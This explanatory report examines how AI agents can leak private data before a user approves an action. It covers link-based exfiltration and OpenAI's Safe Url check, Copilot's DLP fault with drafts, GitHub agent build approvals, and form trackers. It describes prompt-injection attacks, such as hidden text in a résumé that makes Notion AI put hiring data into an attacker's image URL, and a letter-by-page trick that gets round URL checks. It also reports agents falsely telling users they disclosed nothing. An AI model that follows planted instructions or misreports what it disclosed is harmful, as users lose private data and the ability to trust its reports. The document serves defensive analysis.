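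An agent often finds out what it needs only as it works, so a narrow permission will sometimes leave out a file that turns out to matter. The agent can then ask for that file by name, but it has to wait for an answer. The person can still refuse before the agent opens the file.

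## Web requests that carry private data: OpenAI's check on links

If a person refuses to let an agent open a file, the file stays closed. But once the agent has opened a file, it can pass the contents to outsiders while still preparing a draft, without sending anyone a message, by requesting a web page.

Every web request sends the site the page's address, or URL, which the site usually logs. The address may contain private text, as addresses from search forms often do. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address on an attacker's site that ends in "collect?data=" followed by something private. Once the agent requests that address, the attacker can read the private text in the site's log, whatever page the site returns.

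The request goes out before any final approval, often without anyone clicking. Browsers load a page's images automatically, so if an agent inserts an image from an attacker's address, the browser sends a request there as soon as the page appears. Chat services such as Slack and Discord also fetch any posted link to show a title and a preview picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, warned that a chatbot with access to private data could be tricked into posting a link that contains the data, and fetching the preview would then deliver it. Developers whose apps post to Slack can turn off previews for those messages. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can use through messaging apps, is exposed to this attack by default on Telegram.

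### Notion's warning came after the request

Notion, which makes software for companies' shared documents and databases, introduced agents in September 2025. Researchers at CodeIntegrity soon showed how an attacker could use one to steal data. They hid instructions in a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. When a user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instructions and sent client data to an outside server through its web search tool. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), Notion responded by requiring a user's approval before an agent opens any suspicious or model-generated link. Administrators can also set rules for these links or turn off the agents' web access.

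This was the right place for an approval, because a refusal would stop the request itself. But three months later, researchers found a way around it.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which a user uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks Notion AI to update the notes in a hiring tracker. The résumé contains a prompt injection in tiny white letters on a white background. Notion AI follows the injection, adds all the text in the tracker to the end of an address on the attacker's site, and inserts an "image" with that address into the document. The user then sees a warning and is asked whether to trust the site. By then, Notion has saved the edit and the user's browser has tried to load the image, so the attacker's log holds salary expectations, comments on candidates and other internal details.

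Refusing at that point would have changed nothing except, perhaps, how the document looked. Those harmed included job candidates, who never saw the warning. Notion asked the right question, but only after the step it concerned. Saving the edit only after the user answered would have prevented the loss.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that receives security reports for other companies. HackerOne's staff closed the report as "Not Applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion's team contacted PromptArmor the same day, and a fix for document edits was in place that night.

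The same researchers found a related problem in Notion Mail's drafting assistant, which displayed images inside email drafts. A user who asked for a draft based on one trusted page and one untrusted page could leak the trusted one, because displaying the draft for review could itself send the data. PromptArmor records no fix for the email drafts.

### How OpenAI's check works

To prevent such leaks, OpenAI tries to detect malicious instructions and also checks what the agent is about to send, using a mechanism it calls Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the company doesn't rely on detection alone because attackers increasingly write messages that read like ordinary office requests, which software that screens incoming text usually misses. Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025 that succeeded against ChatGPT in half of their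 tests.

The check is based on the idea that if an address already exists on the public web, independently of a user's conversation, it probably doesn't contain that user's secrets.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that moves from page to page and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it finds a match, the agent loads the page or image. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user the address with a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

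Suppose a malicious page tells Marta's agent to load an address on the attacker's site with her passport number at the end. The crawler may well have recorded the attacker's home page, but nobody has published an address that ends with Marta's number. The check therefore finds no match, and the agent doesn't load the address automatically. The check works even if neither the agent nor OpenAI has noticed anything suspicious about the page.

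*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says that, as far as its author understands, ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of that chat. This is sensible because the user has already chosen the destination.

### Why a list of trusted sites was not enough

OpenAI rejected the simpler rule of letting agents open only well-known sites for two reasons. Many reputable sites have addresses that forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also trigger frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

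Matching the whole address works well against forwarding. A trusted site can forward Marta's passport number only if the agent first sends the number to that site as part of an address. That address would also be new, so the check would flag it before any forwarding began.

It is less clear whether the check solves the problem of too many warnings. A crawler will miss a page published this morning, and some sites ask crawlers not to index their pages. OpenAI acknowledges that users have to approve certain links on those sites in particular. An agent also creates new addresses for harmless reasons, for instance when it enters dates on a hotel site. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives figures for how often users see the warning or what they do next. If most of them click "open", the check gives much less protection in those cases.

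### What can still get out

OpenAI says the check is meant only to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It doesn't verify that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, and a user can still approve a harmful link.

The guarantee itself also has a gap, which OpenAI concedes in the accompanying technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to Embrace The Red. An agent can disclose information by choosing which public pages to open. Suppose the crawler has recorded all 36 pages of an attacker's blog, and the attacker assigns one page to each letter and digit. Hidden instructions tell the agent to spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. Every address passes the check because none contains anything private, yet the attacker can read the secret from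 the sequence of visits.

The blog's author suggests two ways to make this harder. OpenAI could store each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit would not reach the site, or it could stop an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Both would interfere with spelling out data, since most words and numbers repeat a character. But a patient attacker could get around them. To steal a nine-digit number, the attacker could publish 3,000 numbered pages, a thousand for each group of three digits. The agent would then need to open only three different pages, in any order.

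The check still makes theft much slower. The attack on Notion took a whole hiring tracker in one request, while spelling it out a character at a time would take thousands of requests. But a name or password is short enough to steal this way. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude that extracted the user's name, home city and employer through a site that offered a link for each letter. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

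The check also works only where developers have installed it. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI added an early version in December 2023 but left it out of parts of ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. By March 2026, OpenAI was also applying Safe Url to pages and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a tool that gathers sources and writes a report. ChatGPT can build and run small programs in Canvas and Apps. OpenAI runs these in an isolated environment and asks for the user's consent if a program tries to communicate unexpectedly.

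### A search with no attacker

An agent can also disclose private information when no one is trying to steal it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a mild example. A user who lives in London asks where to find cars nearby, and ChatGPT offers a link to a car site's London page. The link is useful, but opening it reveals to the car site that the user lives in London.

Search queries reveal more, because they must describe what the user wants. In an invented example, Nadia asks an agent to draft an email to her manager requesting a morning off. Her calendar for 14 March lists a fertility clinic in Leeds, with no time or street address. The agent searches for clinics and looks up travel times to estimate how long she will be away, then writes a draft that mentions only "an appointment". Nadia decides to speak to her manager in person and discards the draft.

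| Request (invented) | Who receives it | What it reveals | What OpenAI's check would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search for "fertility clinic Leeds open 14 March" | The search provider | A type of treatment, a city and a date | Probably nothing |
| A clinic's public page of opening hours | The clinic's website | That someone is interested in the clinic | Let the agent load it, if the crawler has recorded it |
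| A route planner's address with the clinic and date filled in | The route planner | A destination and a date | Flag it, unless the same address is already public |
| An image address containing the calendar entry, planted by an attacker | The attacker | The calendar entry | Flag it |

The draft kept Nadia's treatment from her manager, while the search had already told a company about it. Rejecting the draft couldn't change that.

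The first row includes "probably" because OpenAI has described the check in two ways. The January guarantee covers addresses that an agent fetches, and a query that ChatGPT passes to a search company is a different kind of request. In March OpenAI wrote that the mechanism also covers searches in Deep Research and is designed to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party. But almost every useful query contains such information. If the check stopped all these queries, Nadia would have to approve nearly every search, and if it let ordinary ones through, it would let hers through too. OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the check tells them apart.

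Agents also write queries that the user has never seen. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. If a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, ChatGPT might search for the protein first and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names one drug. These queries can include private details. In an example from Microsoft, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot who their manager is and what public information exists about that person. Copilot finds the name in the company's data and sends it to Bing as a search.

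OpenAI says the queries it sends to Bing carry no account, device or session identifiers and no IP address, although it may share an approximate location. This would help Nadia a good deal, since Bing would learn that somebody was looking for a fertility clinic but not that it was her. Leaving out identifiers doesn't help when the query itself names a person, as in Microsoft's example.

### Putting several queries together

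A series of web queries may reveal a lot even when each query reveals little. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outsider could learn from such a series. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to go back and forth between a company's private documents and the web. A second language model acted as the eavesdropper and received the agent's web queries in order, but not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its answer.

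One example concerns a shop called Lee's Market. The agent searches the web twice for the shop's traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private file. The next question depends on that number, so the agent includes "15%" in a search about something else. No single query reveals the secret, but an eavesdropper can combine them to infer that the shop's online traffic grew by 15%.

The researchers counted a run as a leak if any of the eavesdropper's answers or claims at least partly matched a private fact. Agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of runs. Telling agents to protect privacy helped only some models. Training them only to answer correctly made the leaks worse, which is a concern for products whose makers compete on accuracy. When the researchers also penalised revealing queries during training, leaks fell to 6.5% of runs and accuracy rose from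 48.7% to 58.1%, so many of the revealing queries were unnecessary.

These rates don't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary use. The company documents are synthetic, and the researchers designed the tasks to induce leaks. In one of the tests, the eavesdropper also received the private questions and only had to supply the answers, which the researchers say slightly overstates the risk. They also call it a stress test to assume that an observer sees every query. A search company that receives queries without session identifiers, as OpenAI says Bing does, would have trouble connecting the "15%" to Lee's Market.

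Running the agent on one's own computer would have kept Heppner's notes from Anthropic, but an agent that does research on the web still has to contact websites, and that traffic can reveal private information. Encryption hides the queries and pages, but the names of the sites often remain visible to somebody watching the network, such as an internet provider. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) reports that the sequence of sites, together with the size and timing of the traffic, can be enough to infer what the user asked.

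### Stopping requests before they leave

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive material. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* adds that no live browsing requests leave the company's network. Outside sites therefore receive no visits to log, which also closes the gap that the 36-page trick exploits, at least for browsing. In this mode, search results may be old or missing, and Deep Research and agent mode don't work. OpenAI doesn't promise that nothing can leak, because connected apps may still provide a way out. The setting also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

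Notion customers have less drastic options. Administrators can restrict which addresses agents can visit, and PromptArmor recommends a setting that makes Notion AI ask for confirmation before each web request. With a similar setting, Nadia would have had to approve all the harmless requests too, but she would have seen the words "fertility clinic" before the search company did, and could have told the agent to skip the search and allow three hours.

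## Drafts that other software reads or acts on: Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub

Nadia discarded her draft before her manager could see it, but whether it stayed private also depends on where the agent had saved it. An agent that saves a draft in a hosted service places a copy on a company's servers. The owner's other devices then receive that copy, and colleagues and other programs may receive it too.

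### What saving a draft does

Programs can use Gmail through its API, a set of commands that Google publishes for developers. When an agent uses the API to create a draft, it sends Google the whole message, including the recipients and any attachments, and Google stores it in the mailbox with a draft label. The addressee receives nothing, but the draft soon appears on the owner's phone and laptop, and Gmail's search can find it. Any program that the owner has allowed to read the mailbox can also read the draft, as can a human assistant with delegated access to the account.

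Google offers no permission that lets a program save drafts but not send them. An agent stops at the draft because its developers built it that way, and Google would let it send the message.

Deleting a draft through the API removes it immediately, without moving it to the bin. Creating a draft is therefore reversible, except for anything another program copied from it before it was deleted.

Google Docs saves continuously, so if Marta's agent writes a proposal in a document that she shares with four colleagues, they can watch the text appear. If she deletes it, anyone with editing rights can still find it in the version history. In suggestion mode, an editor accepts or rejects each change, which protects the document from a bad edit, but colleagues who can comment or edit see the suggestion while Marta is still deciding.

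Autosave keeps people from losing work, but a product that uses it has to be careful about what it counts as approval. Notion AI was not careful enough in PromptArmor's test with the hiring tracker, because it saved the edit before the user had answered.

### Copilot and the Drafts folder

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its chat function searches a user's emails, documents and messages to answer questions. Companies that want to keep some material away from it can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to files and emails, then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that prohibits Copilot from processing anything with that label.

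Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the intended behavior. The site's author sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule hides the email's text but still lets Copilot reveal that the email exists. Microsoft confirms in its documentation that excluded items may still appear among an answer's citations.

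In early 2026 the rule failed for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in those folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. The Drafts folder holds messages that users have not yet decided to send.

Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company logged the fault on 3 February and within three hours had found the cause and begun to deploy a patch. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the start of the repair to 10 February instead. Around that date Microsoft listed the fault as ongoing since 21 January, but it is unclear whether the software broke that day or customers only noticed the problem then. TechInformed reports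 that the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February. Microsoft later told reporters that it had updated the configuration for enterprise customers worldwide.

The first alert described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". In The Stack's view, this mild wording helps explain why the fault went largely unnoticed for two weeks. If administrators had known that a confidentiality rule was failing, they could have asked staff to empty their Drafts folders or temporarily stop using Copilot.

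Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations or emails the fault affected, but the number could be large because Microsoft 365 Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the fault internally.

### Who could see the summaries

Copilot answers each question using the permissions of the person who asks it. Microsoft said that the fault returned content from emails the user had written, stored in their own Outlook folders, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If Marta had labelled a draft confidential, Copilot could have summarised it for her, but not for a colleague without access to it.

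If Microsoft's own account is right, the fault was less alarming than a headline like ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* suggests. The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations, or left them, and got no answer. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which can be true only in the sense that customers' rules were still in place, because Copilot was not following those rules in two folders.

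Office365ITPros suggests that exposing drafts may matter less than exposing sent mail, since a draft is personal to the user and nobody else has received it, but adds that Copilot should still obey the policy. This is right about secrecy, but drafts staged by an agent raise a problem that sent mail does not, because they may contain something the user has rejected.

Suppose Marta refused to send her agent's email to the client in Lisbon but never deleted it. A month later a colleague takes over the client, and Marta asks an assistant to summarise her correspondence for him. The assistant finds the draft and writes that she offered to visit in May. It has stayed within her permissions and shown the draft only to her, but if she forwards the summary without checking it, the colleague will think she made an offer she never made. A confidentiality label wouldn't have helped, because nobody labels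 an ordinary email about travel. The reports on the Copilot fault don't describe a mistake of this kind, but it can happen without a software fault if an assistant searches drafts and doesn't make clear that they are drafts.

Microsoft's documentation leaves some doubt about how far the label rule is meant to protect drafts. It lists the emails covered as those "sent on or after January 1, 2025", which, read literally, excludes unsent drafts. But Microsoft's statement treats the summarising of labelled drafts as unintended. The documentation also says that the rule does not cover calendar invitations.

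### Draft code that starts a build

Programmers use a more formal kind of draft called a pull request. Many teams keep their code on GitHub, a hosting service that Microsoft owns. A developer who wants to change the code works on a separate copy, called a branch, uploads ("pushes") the changes to GitHub, and opens a pull request asking the team to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues read the request and accept or refuse it, so the work is staged and the merge is the action that waits for approval.

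GitHub lets developers mark a pull request as a draft, which blocks merging and shows colleagues that the work is unfinished. Everyone who can see the project can still see the draft, including anyone on the web if the project is public. GitHub also notifies people who follow all of the project's activity.

A draft pull request can also set off other software. Teams commonly set up automatic builds, which GitHub calls Actions workflows. When someone opens or updates a pull request, a computer fetches the proposed code, builds the program and runs its tests. GitHub also starts these workflows for drafts unless the team has configured them not to.

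The build therefore runs code that nobody has accepted, and the workflow running it may have access to passwords and tokens, as well as permission to change the project. Some teams use a workflow to put a preview of their website online for every pull request. If an agent drafts a page announcing a new product, such a workflow could publish the announcement at a preview address before an editor has read it. Closing the pull request keeps the page off the main site, but people may already have seen the preview. If a test in the same build wrote to a shared database, someone has to clean that up separately.

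GitHub's coding agent, also named Copilot, opens a pull request, pushes its changes and then requests a review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). The changes are already on GitHub's servers when the agent first asks a person to look at them.

### The approval before the build

GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. After the agent pushes code, the workflows on its pull requests, including the build, do not run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". In 2025, GitHub advised reviewers to inspect the proposed changes before clicking, especially changes in the folder that defines the workflows. Those changes can alter what the build does, so a person who approves them unread may be approving new commands as well as new code.

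This approval comes before the effects it controls. If the reviewer refuses, the build doesn't run, the preview page doesn't appear, and the code gets no access to the team's passwords. Refusing at the merge would be too late to prevent these effects.

On 13 March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets a project's administrators drop the human approval so that builds run at once. Unless they switch it on, a person still has to approve. GitHub offered the choice for speed, because the approval step delays test results. An agent that opens a pull request on Friday evening may not get its results until Monday. Skipping approval is a sensible risk for some teams, particularly those whose builds hold no passwords. But if a team's builds can publish software to customers, the setting removes the human check before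 the agent's code runs with the ability to publish.

The agent's code has usually run at least once before a person sees the approval button. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) describes how the agent makes changes and runs the team's tests in its own cloud development environment before it pushes anything. The approval protects whatever the team's workflows can reach, but any passwords the company put into the agent's environment have already been exposed by then.

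That 24 March announcement also changed what happens when a developer asks the agent to change an existing pull request. Previously, the agent opened a second pull request on top of the first, and the developer could decline the second without touching the original. Now the agent pushes its changes to the existing pull request, though a developer can ask it to open a second one instead. A developer who dislikes the result has to reverse a change on a branch that colleagues may already have downloaded. GitHub keeps the earlier versions, so this is possible, but it takes more work than declining a pull request.

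### Comments and approvals that software acts on

Review comments can be tentative too. A reviewer might write "maybe this function should go" while still thinking about it. Until August 2025, the agent could treat such a comment as a command and change the code. GitHub then restricted it to comments that mention "@copilot" and come from someone with permission to change the project. Reviewers can now think aloud without triggering changes, and they only have to add one word when they want the agent to act. The same rule would suit other places where agents read people's unfinished notes.

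Software can now also approve changes. Copilot can review pull requests and comment on them, and GitHub has made it easier to request these reviews on drafts. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, says that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. By default, this assessment is only advisory, but if a team turns approvals on, Copilot can submit one that counts towards the number the project requires before a merge. GitHub cancels that approval if someone pushes new changes afterwards, as it would a human reviewer's.

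A project that requires one approval could then meet that requirement without a person reviewing the code. If its administrators had also switched on the March setting, an agent's change could be written, built and reviewed before any person read it. Somebody would still have to merge it, unless the team had automated merging too. Both settings are off by default. A team that has turned on the first should notice that turning on the second removes the human check that made up for it.

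### Keeping drafts local

An agent can avoid most of these effects by not saving the draft in a shared place until the user approves it. Marta's agent could have shown her the email only on the approval screen, and a coding agent on a developer's own computer can record its changes there and push them only after the developer has read them. If the user refuses, nothing is left in the mailbox or on GitHub. With a hosted model, the provider has still received the text, as Anthropic received Heppner's.

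Keeping drafts on the user's own machine would remove most of what makes hosted drafts useful. Marta could not start reading the email on her laptop and finish on her phone, and she would lose it if the laptop failed. A developer's colleagues could not comment on the code, and the team's builds could not test it, until it left the developer's machine.

An assistant that runs inside the word processor can also reach drafts stored locally. In an April 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation, the label rule for files covered only those stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, two of the company's online services. Under this rule, a confidential draft on a laptop's disk therefore had less protection from Copilot than one in those services. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, extends the rule to local devices and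 any other storage that Office apps can open.

### Hiding drafts from other agents

A mail service could keep drafts on its servers but leave them out of what other agents can search. Marta's draft would still sync, and the assistant summarising her correspondence would see only messages she had sent. But if she wanted the assistant to finish an email she had begun the night before, she would have to open the draft and give it access.

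Microsoft's label rule already has a drawback of this kind. Copilot switches off in Word, Excel or PowerPoint while a file covered by the rule is open in that program, so people working on the most sensitive documents lose its help. The rule also works only if somebody has labeled the file, and an agent's new draft may not have a label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (December 2026) reported that Microsoft was planning a control to keep unlabeled sensitive items out of answers from Cowork, another of its AI products, and expected to release it in January 2027.

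An exclusion works only as long as the provider's software enforces it. The organisations affected in February had set up their rules correctly and could not have prevented the fault. The cloud architect Harry Mylonas told The Stack that a customer's security in such a system is only as strong as "the provider's latest code push". To check that an exclusion still works, an administrator can repeat the Project Bunny test every few weeks, asking Copilot about a labelled draft as well as a sent message. The test succeeds only if Copilot refuses in both folders.

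### Holding automation until someone approves

GitHub's default lets people see and discuss the draft while the builds wait for approval. The wait often delays the same people who are asked to approve the builds. A reviewer with fifteen agent pull requests may start approving builds without reading the changes, much as the developer on OpenAI's forum feared would happen with approvals for reads.

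Splitting the builds would reduce the number of clicks. Tests that need no passwords and write to nothing shared can run immediately, because they leave little more than a log and some used computer time if the change is later refused. Steps that publish a page, contact customers or use a password can wait until after the merge. GitHub's setting applies to a whole project, so before allowing builds to run without approval, a team would have to move those steps out of the workflows that pull requests trigger. The agent would then get its test results on Friday evening, and the product announcement would stay offline until an editor accepted it.

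## Forms filled in but not submitted: the Leaky Forms study

On GitHub, a team can keep software from acting on an agent's draft. Someone who has an agent fill in a web form usually can't, because the form is on another company's website, and programs on the page can read a field while the agent is still typing in it.

Browser agents commonly fill in a form and leave the last step to the user. One example is Chrome's auto browse, which lets Google's Gemini model operate the browser. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation before submitting a web form, and may hand the task back to the user to finish a payment or create an account. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the user has to press the buy button when shopping. In a later version of the help page, Google warns that Gemini can share the user's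 information with websites and may draw on connected apps such as Google Workspace to complete a task.

ChatGPT's agent uses a virtual browser and looks at screenshots to decide where to click and what to type. OpenAI writes that the agent asks permission before "actions of consequence", which clearly include placing an order. On some sites, typing an email address into a box sends the address to several companies, though the action looks inconsequential.

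### How a page reads a field before submission

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. The site's owner writes some of them and adds others from outside companies that measure traffic, sell advertising or record visits. Any of these scripts can register an *event listener*, which makes the browser run a piece of code whenever a certain event occurs, such as a key press or a change in a field. That code can immediately send the typed text to the outside company's server. Other scripts copy the field's contents directly, without a listener.

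Some of this is useful. A search box has to send what someone types in order to suggest searches, and a sign-up form may check whether a username is free. Session replay services record visits so site owners can see where people get stuck, and the recordings can include typed text.

The submit button sends the completed form to the site. It has no control over what the scripts have already sent.

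### A crawl of 100,000 sites

In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) measured how often trackers collect email addresses this way. In May and June 2021 they ran a crawler on the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. On each site it looked for an email field, following up to ten links if the home page had none. It typed an address with irregular pauses between keys, as a person would, then moved to the next field and never submitted the form. Each site got its own address, so the researchers could tell which site had led to any later email.

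Trackers often disguise an email address before sending it, many by using a hash, which is a code computed from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so two companies that both have the address can recognise the person without exchanging it. The researchers therefore searched outgoing traffic for the address in plain text and in many encoded, compressed and hashed forms, including combinations of up to three layers. They counted a leak only if the address went to an outside domain that at least one of four blocklists classed as a tracker, or that they had identified as one. This excluded most legitimate uses, such as checking a username.

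| | Visited from Frankfurt | Visited from New York |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where the crawler filled in an email address | 52,055 | 53,038 |
| Sites that sent it anywhere before submission | 4,395 | 5,518 |
| Sites that sent it to an outside company | 2,633 | 3,790 |
| Sites that sent it to a tracker | 1,844 | 2,950 |

When the crawler visited from the EU, trackers received the address on about 3.5% of the sites where it filled in an email field, compared with about 5.6% from the US. Some companies avoided European visitors, perhaps because of the GDPR. On visits from the US, trackers collected addresses on 19.0% of fashion and beauty sites and 15.1% of shopping sites, but on none of the pornography sites.

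Refusing cookies made little difference. On the 7,720 sites where the crawler recognised a consent dialog, trackers collected email addresses on 201 sites in the EU when the crawler rejected everything and on 202 when it ignored the dialog. In the six weeks after the crawls, the addresses used on the desktop versions of the sites received 290 emails from 88 sites. Most offered a discount or invited the visitor back.

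The crawler also typed passwords, which session replay services collected on 52 sites. Yandex Metrica, a Russian analytics service, collected them on 50 of these. Its filters were meant to exclude password fields but failed on these sites, most of which were built with the popular programming framework React. Senol and colleagues regard all 52 cases as accidental.

The crawler missed email addresses that scripts had disguised in unfamiliar ways, and forms more than one click from the home page. The study may also have overcounted leaks, because the crawler could sometimes fill in a form behind a consent dialog that a real visitor would have had to answer first, and because blocklists can label a harmless service as a tracker.

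### What the sites answered

The researchers wrote to 58 websites and 28 outside companies, using their rights under the GDPR to ask about the collected email addresses. Thirty of the websites and 15 of the companies replied. Several sites, including FiveThirtyEight and Trello, hadn't known about the collection and removed it. Marriott said it used the data for customer care, technical support and fraud prevention. The researchers also sent friendly notices to 33 sites from the American crawl and got no replies.

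Taboola, an advertising company, said it used hashed email addresses to personalise ads and kept them for up to 13 months. It also said it collected them only with consent, but the researchers found cases where it had collected them without consent. ActiveProspect, whose TrustedForm product records people's consent to marketing calls, said it marked data from abandoned forms for deletion within 72 hours and did not share it with anyone, including the site's owner.

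Yandex responded quickly to the report about passwords and released a fix. The analytics company Mixpanel updated its software within two days. LogRocket, another session replay company, never answered, and the leak on its customer's login page lasted more than ten weeks. By February 2022 the researchers could no longer reproduce the email collection on some of the most popular sites, including USA Today and Trello.

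A follow-up looked at the tracking code that Meta and TikTok supply to advertisers. According to Meta's documentation, its code collected data when a visitor clicked Submit, but Acar told Fortune (2022) that the code responded to clicks on any button or link. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Trackers are Not Created Equal* likewise found that Meta's code sometimes can't distinguish a submit button from one like "show more". An agent that fills in a form and then clicks through to the delivery terms could trigger this collection, even if the user later refuses the order.

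### Measurements since 2021

Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, filled in forms on a sample of 15,000 sites from the top million, again without submitting them. Outside scripts listened for key presses on 38.52% of the sites. On at least 3.18%, they also sent the typed text to an outside server, and on 1.09% that text included an email address. Scripts on a further 14.5% of the sites copied form fields without a key-press listener.

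These figures can't show whether the practice has grown or shrunk. The 2025 study counted text sent to any outside company, including search services that need it, while *Leaky Forms* counted only email addresses and passwords sent to trackers.

Collection before submission is much more common on sites that sell insurance enquiries. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (Vekaria, Demir and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 American sites that collect people's details for health insurance quotes and pass them to insurers and brokers. TrustedForm captured email addresses, phone numbers and health conditions before submission on 59 of them, and a similar service, LeadiD, did so on 53.

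After the researchers submitted the forms, they received more than 8,000 marketing calls, and half of the first calls arrived within two minutes. Leaving the forms unsubmitted might well have prevented most of those calls, particularly if ActiveProspect keeps its word about abandoned forms. The researchers submitted every form, so they couldn't test this.

### When an agent does the typing

*Leaky Forms* tested websites with a crawler that typed made-up details, not with an AI agent. Its findings also apply to agents because a script can read a field no matter who filled it in. An agent that fills in a whole value at once may escape scripts that only listen for key presses, but not scripts that copy the field's contents or react when it changes.

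An agent may also visit many more sites than a person would. Suppose that each site with an email field has a 5.6% chance of sending the address to a tracker, the American rate from 2021, and that the sites are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of five sites sends the address is then 1 − 0.944⁵, or about 25%. For twenty sites it is about 68%. At the rate for shopping sites, the chance for five sites is 56%. The real figures today may be quite different, but the risk grows with every form, and having an agent fill in twenty forms takes the user almost no effort.

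In an invented example, Marta asks her agent to compare travel insurance for a trip to Lisbon. It opens five quote forms and enters her name, email address, phone number and date of birth on each. One form has an optional box for medical conditions. The agent finds an old message about asthma medicine in her mailbox and fills in that box too, then stops before clicking "Get quote" on any of the forms. Marta decides that her credit card covers her and tells the agent not to submit them.

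If she had filled in the forms by hand, she might have given up halfway through the second one, and she would probably have left the optional box blank. With the agent, she first sees the word "asthma" on the approval screen, and by then scripts on the form's page may already have sent it to an outside company. A form spread over several pages makes this worse, because the agent may have to press "Next" to reach the final button, and the site can save each page along the way.

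None of these studies tests an AI agent while measuring scripts that read unsubmitted forms. Research on disclosure does suggest that agents often use more information than a task requires. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, along with invented personal details, some of which the tasks didn't need. The agents revealed unneeded details to the sites in every configuration tested. One agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on Amazon, did so 182 times in typed text and 905 times by clicking, for example on a filter that matched a detail about the user.

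Those counts include trivial preferences, such as wanting a Bluetooth device, so they overstate the harm. In a small test with 13 invented users, instructing the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosures per action from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started improved task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. It would also have kept the agent from typing the message about Marta's asthma, because the agent would never have seen it.

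The user may not learn what the agent has revealed, either. *Leaky Forms* covers data typed on a site, but an agent can also carry information from one site to another through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) tested for such leaks with agents whose users had told them to keep certain details private. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final response told the user it had disclosed no personal or account information. An approval screen that relies on the agent's own summary could therefore mislead the user about what the agent has already disclosed.

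### Keeping the values off the page

An agent could prepare its answers in the browser's own side panel and type them into the page only after the user approves. In Marta's case, the page's scripts would have had nothing to read, and she could have deleted the asthma entry before any insurer or tracker received it. This works well for a form that fits on one page.

Many forms don't show all their questions at once. An insurance site may ask about medical conditions only after the visitor enters an age, so the agent can't prepare all the answers in advance. The site may also reject the format of a phone number, and the agent would then have to go back to the user or correct the number itself. Once Marta approves, the agent types everything into the page, where trackers can still read it. She has agreed to deal with the insurer but probably doesn't know about the trackers.

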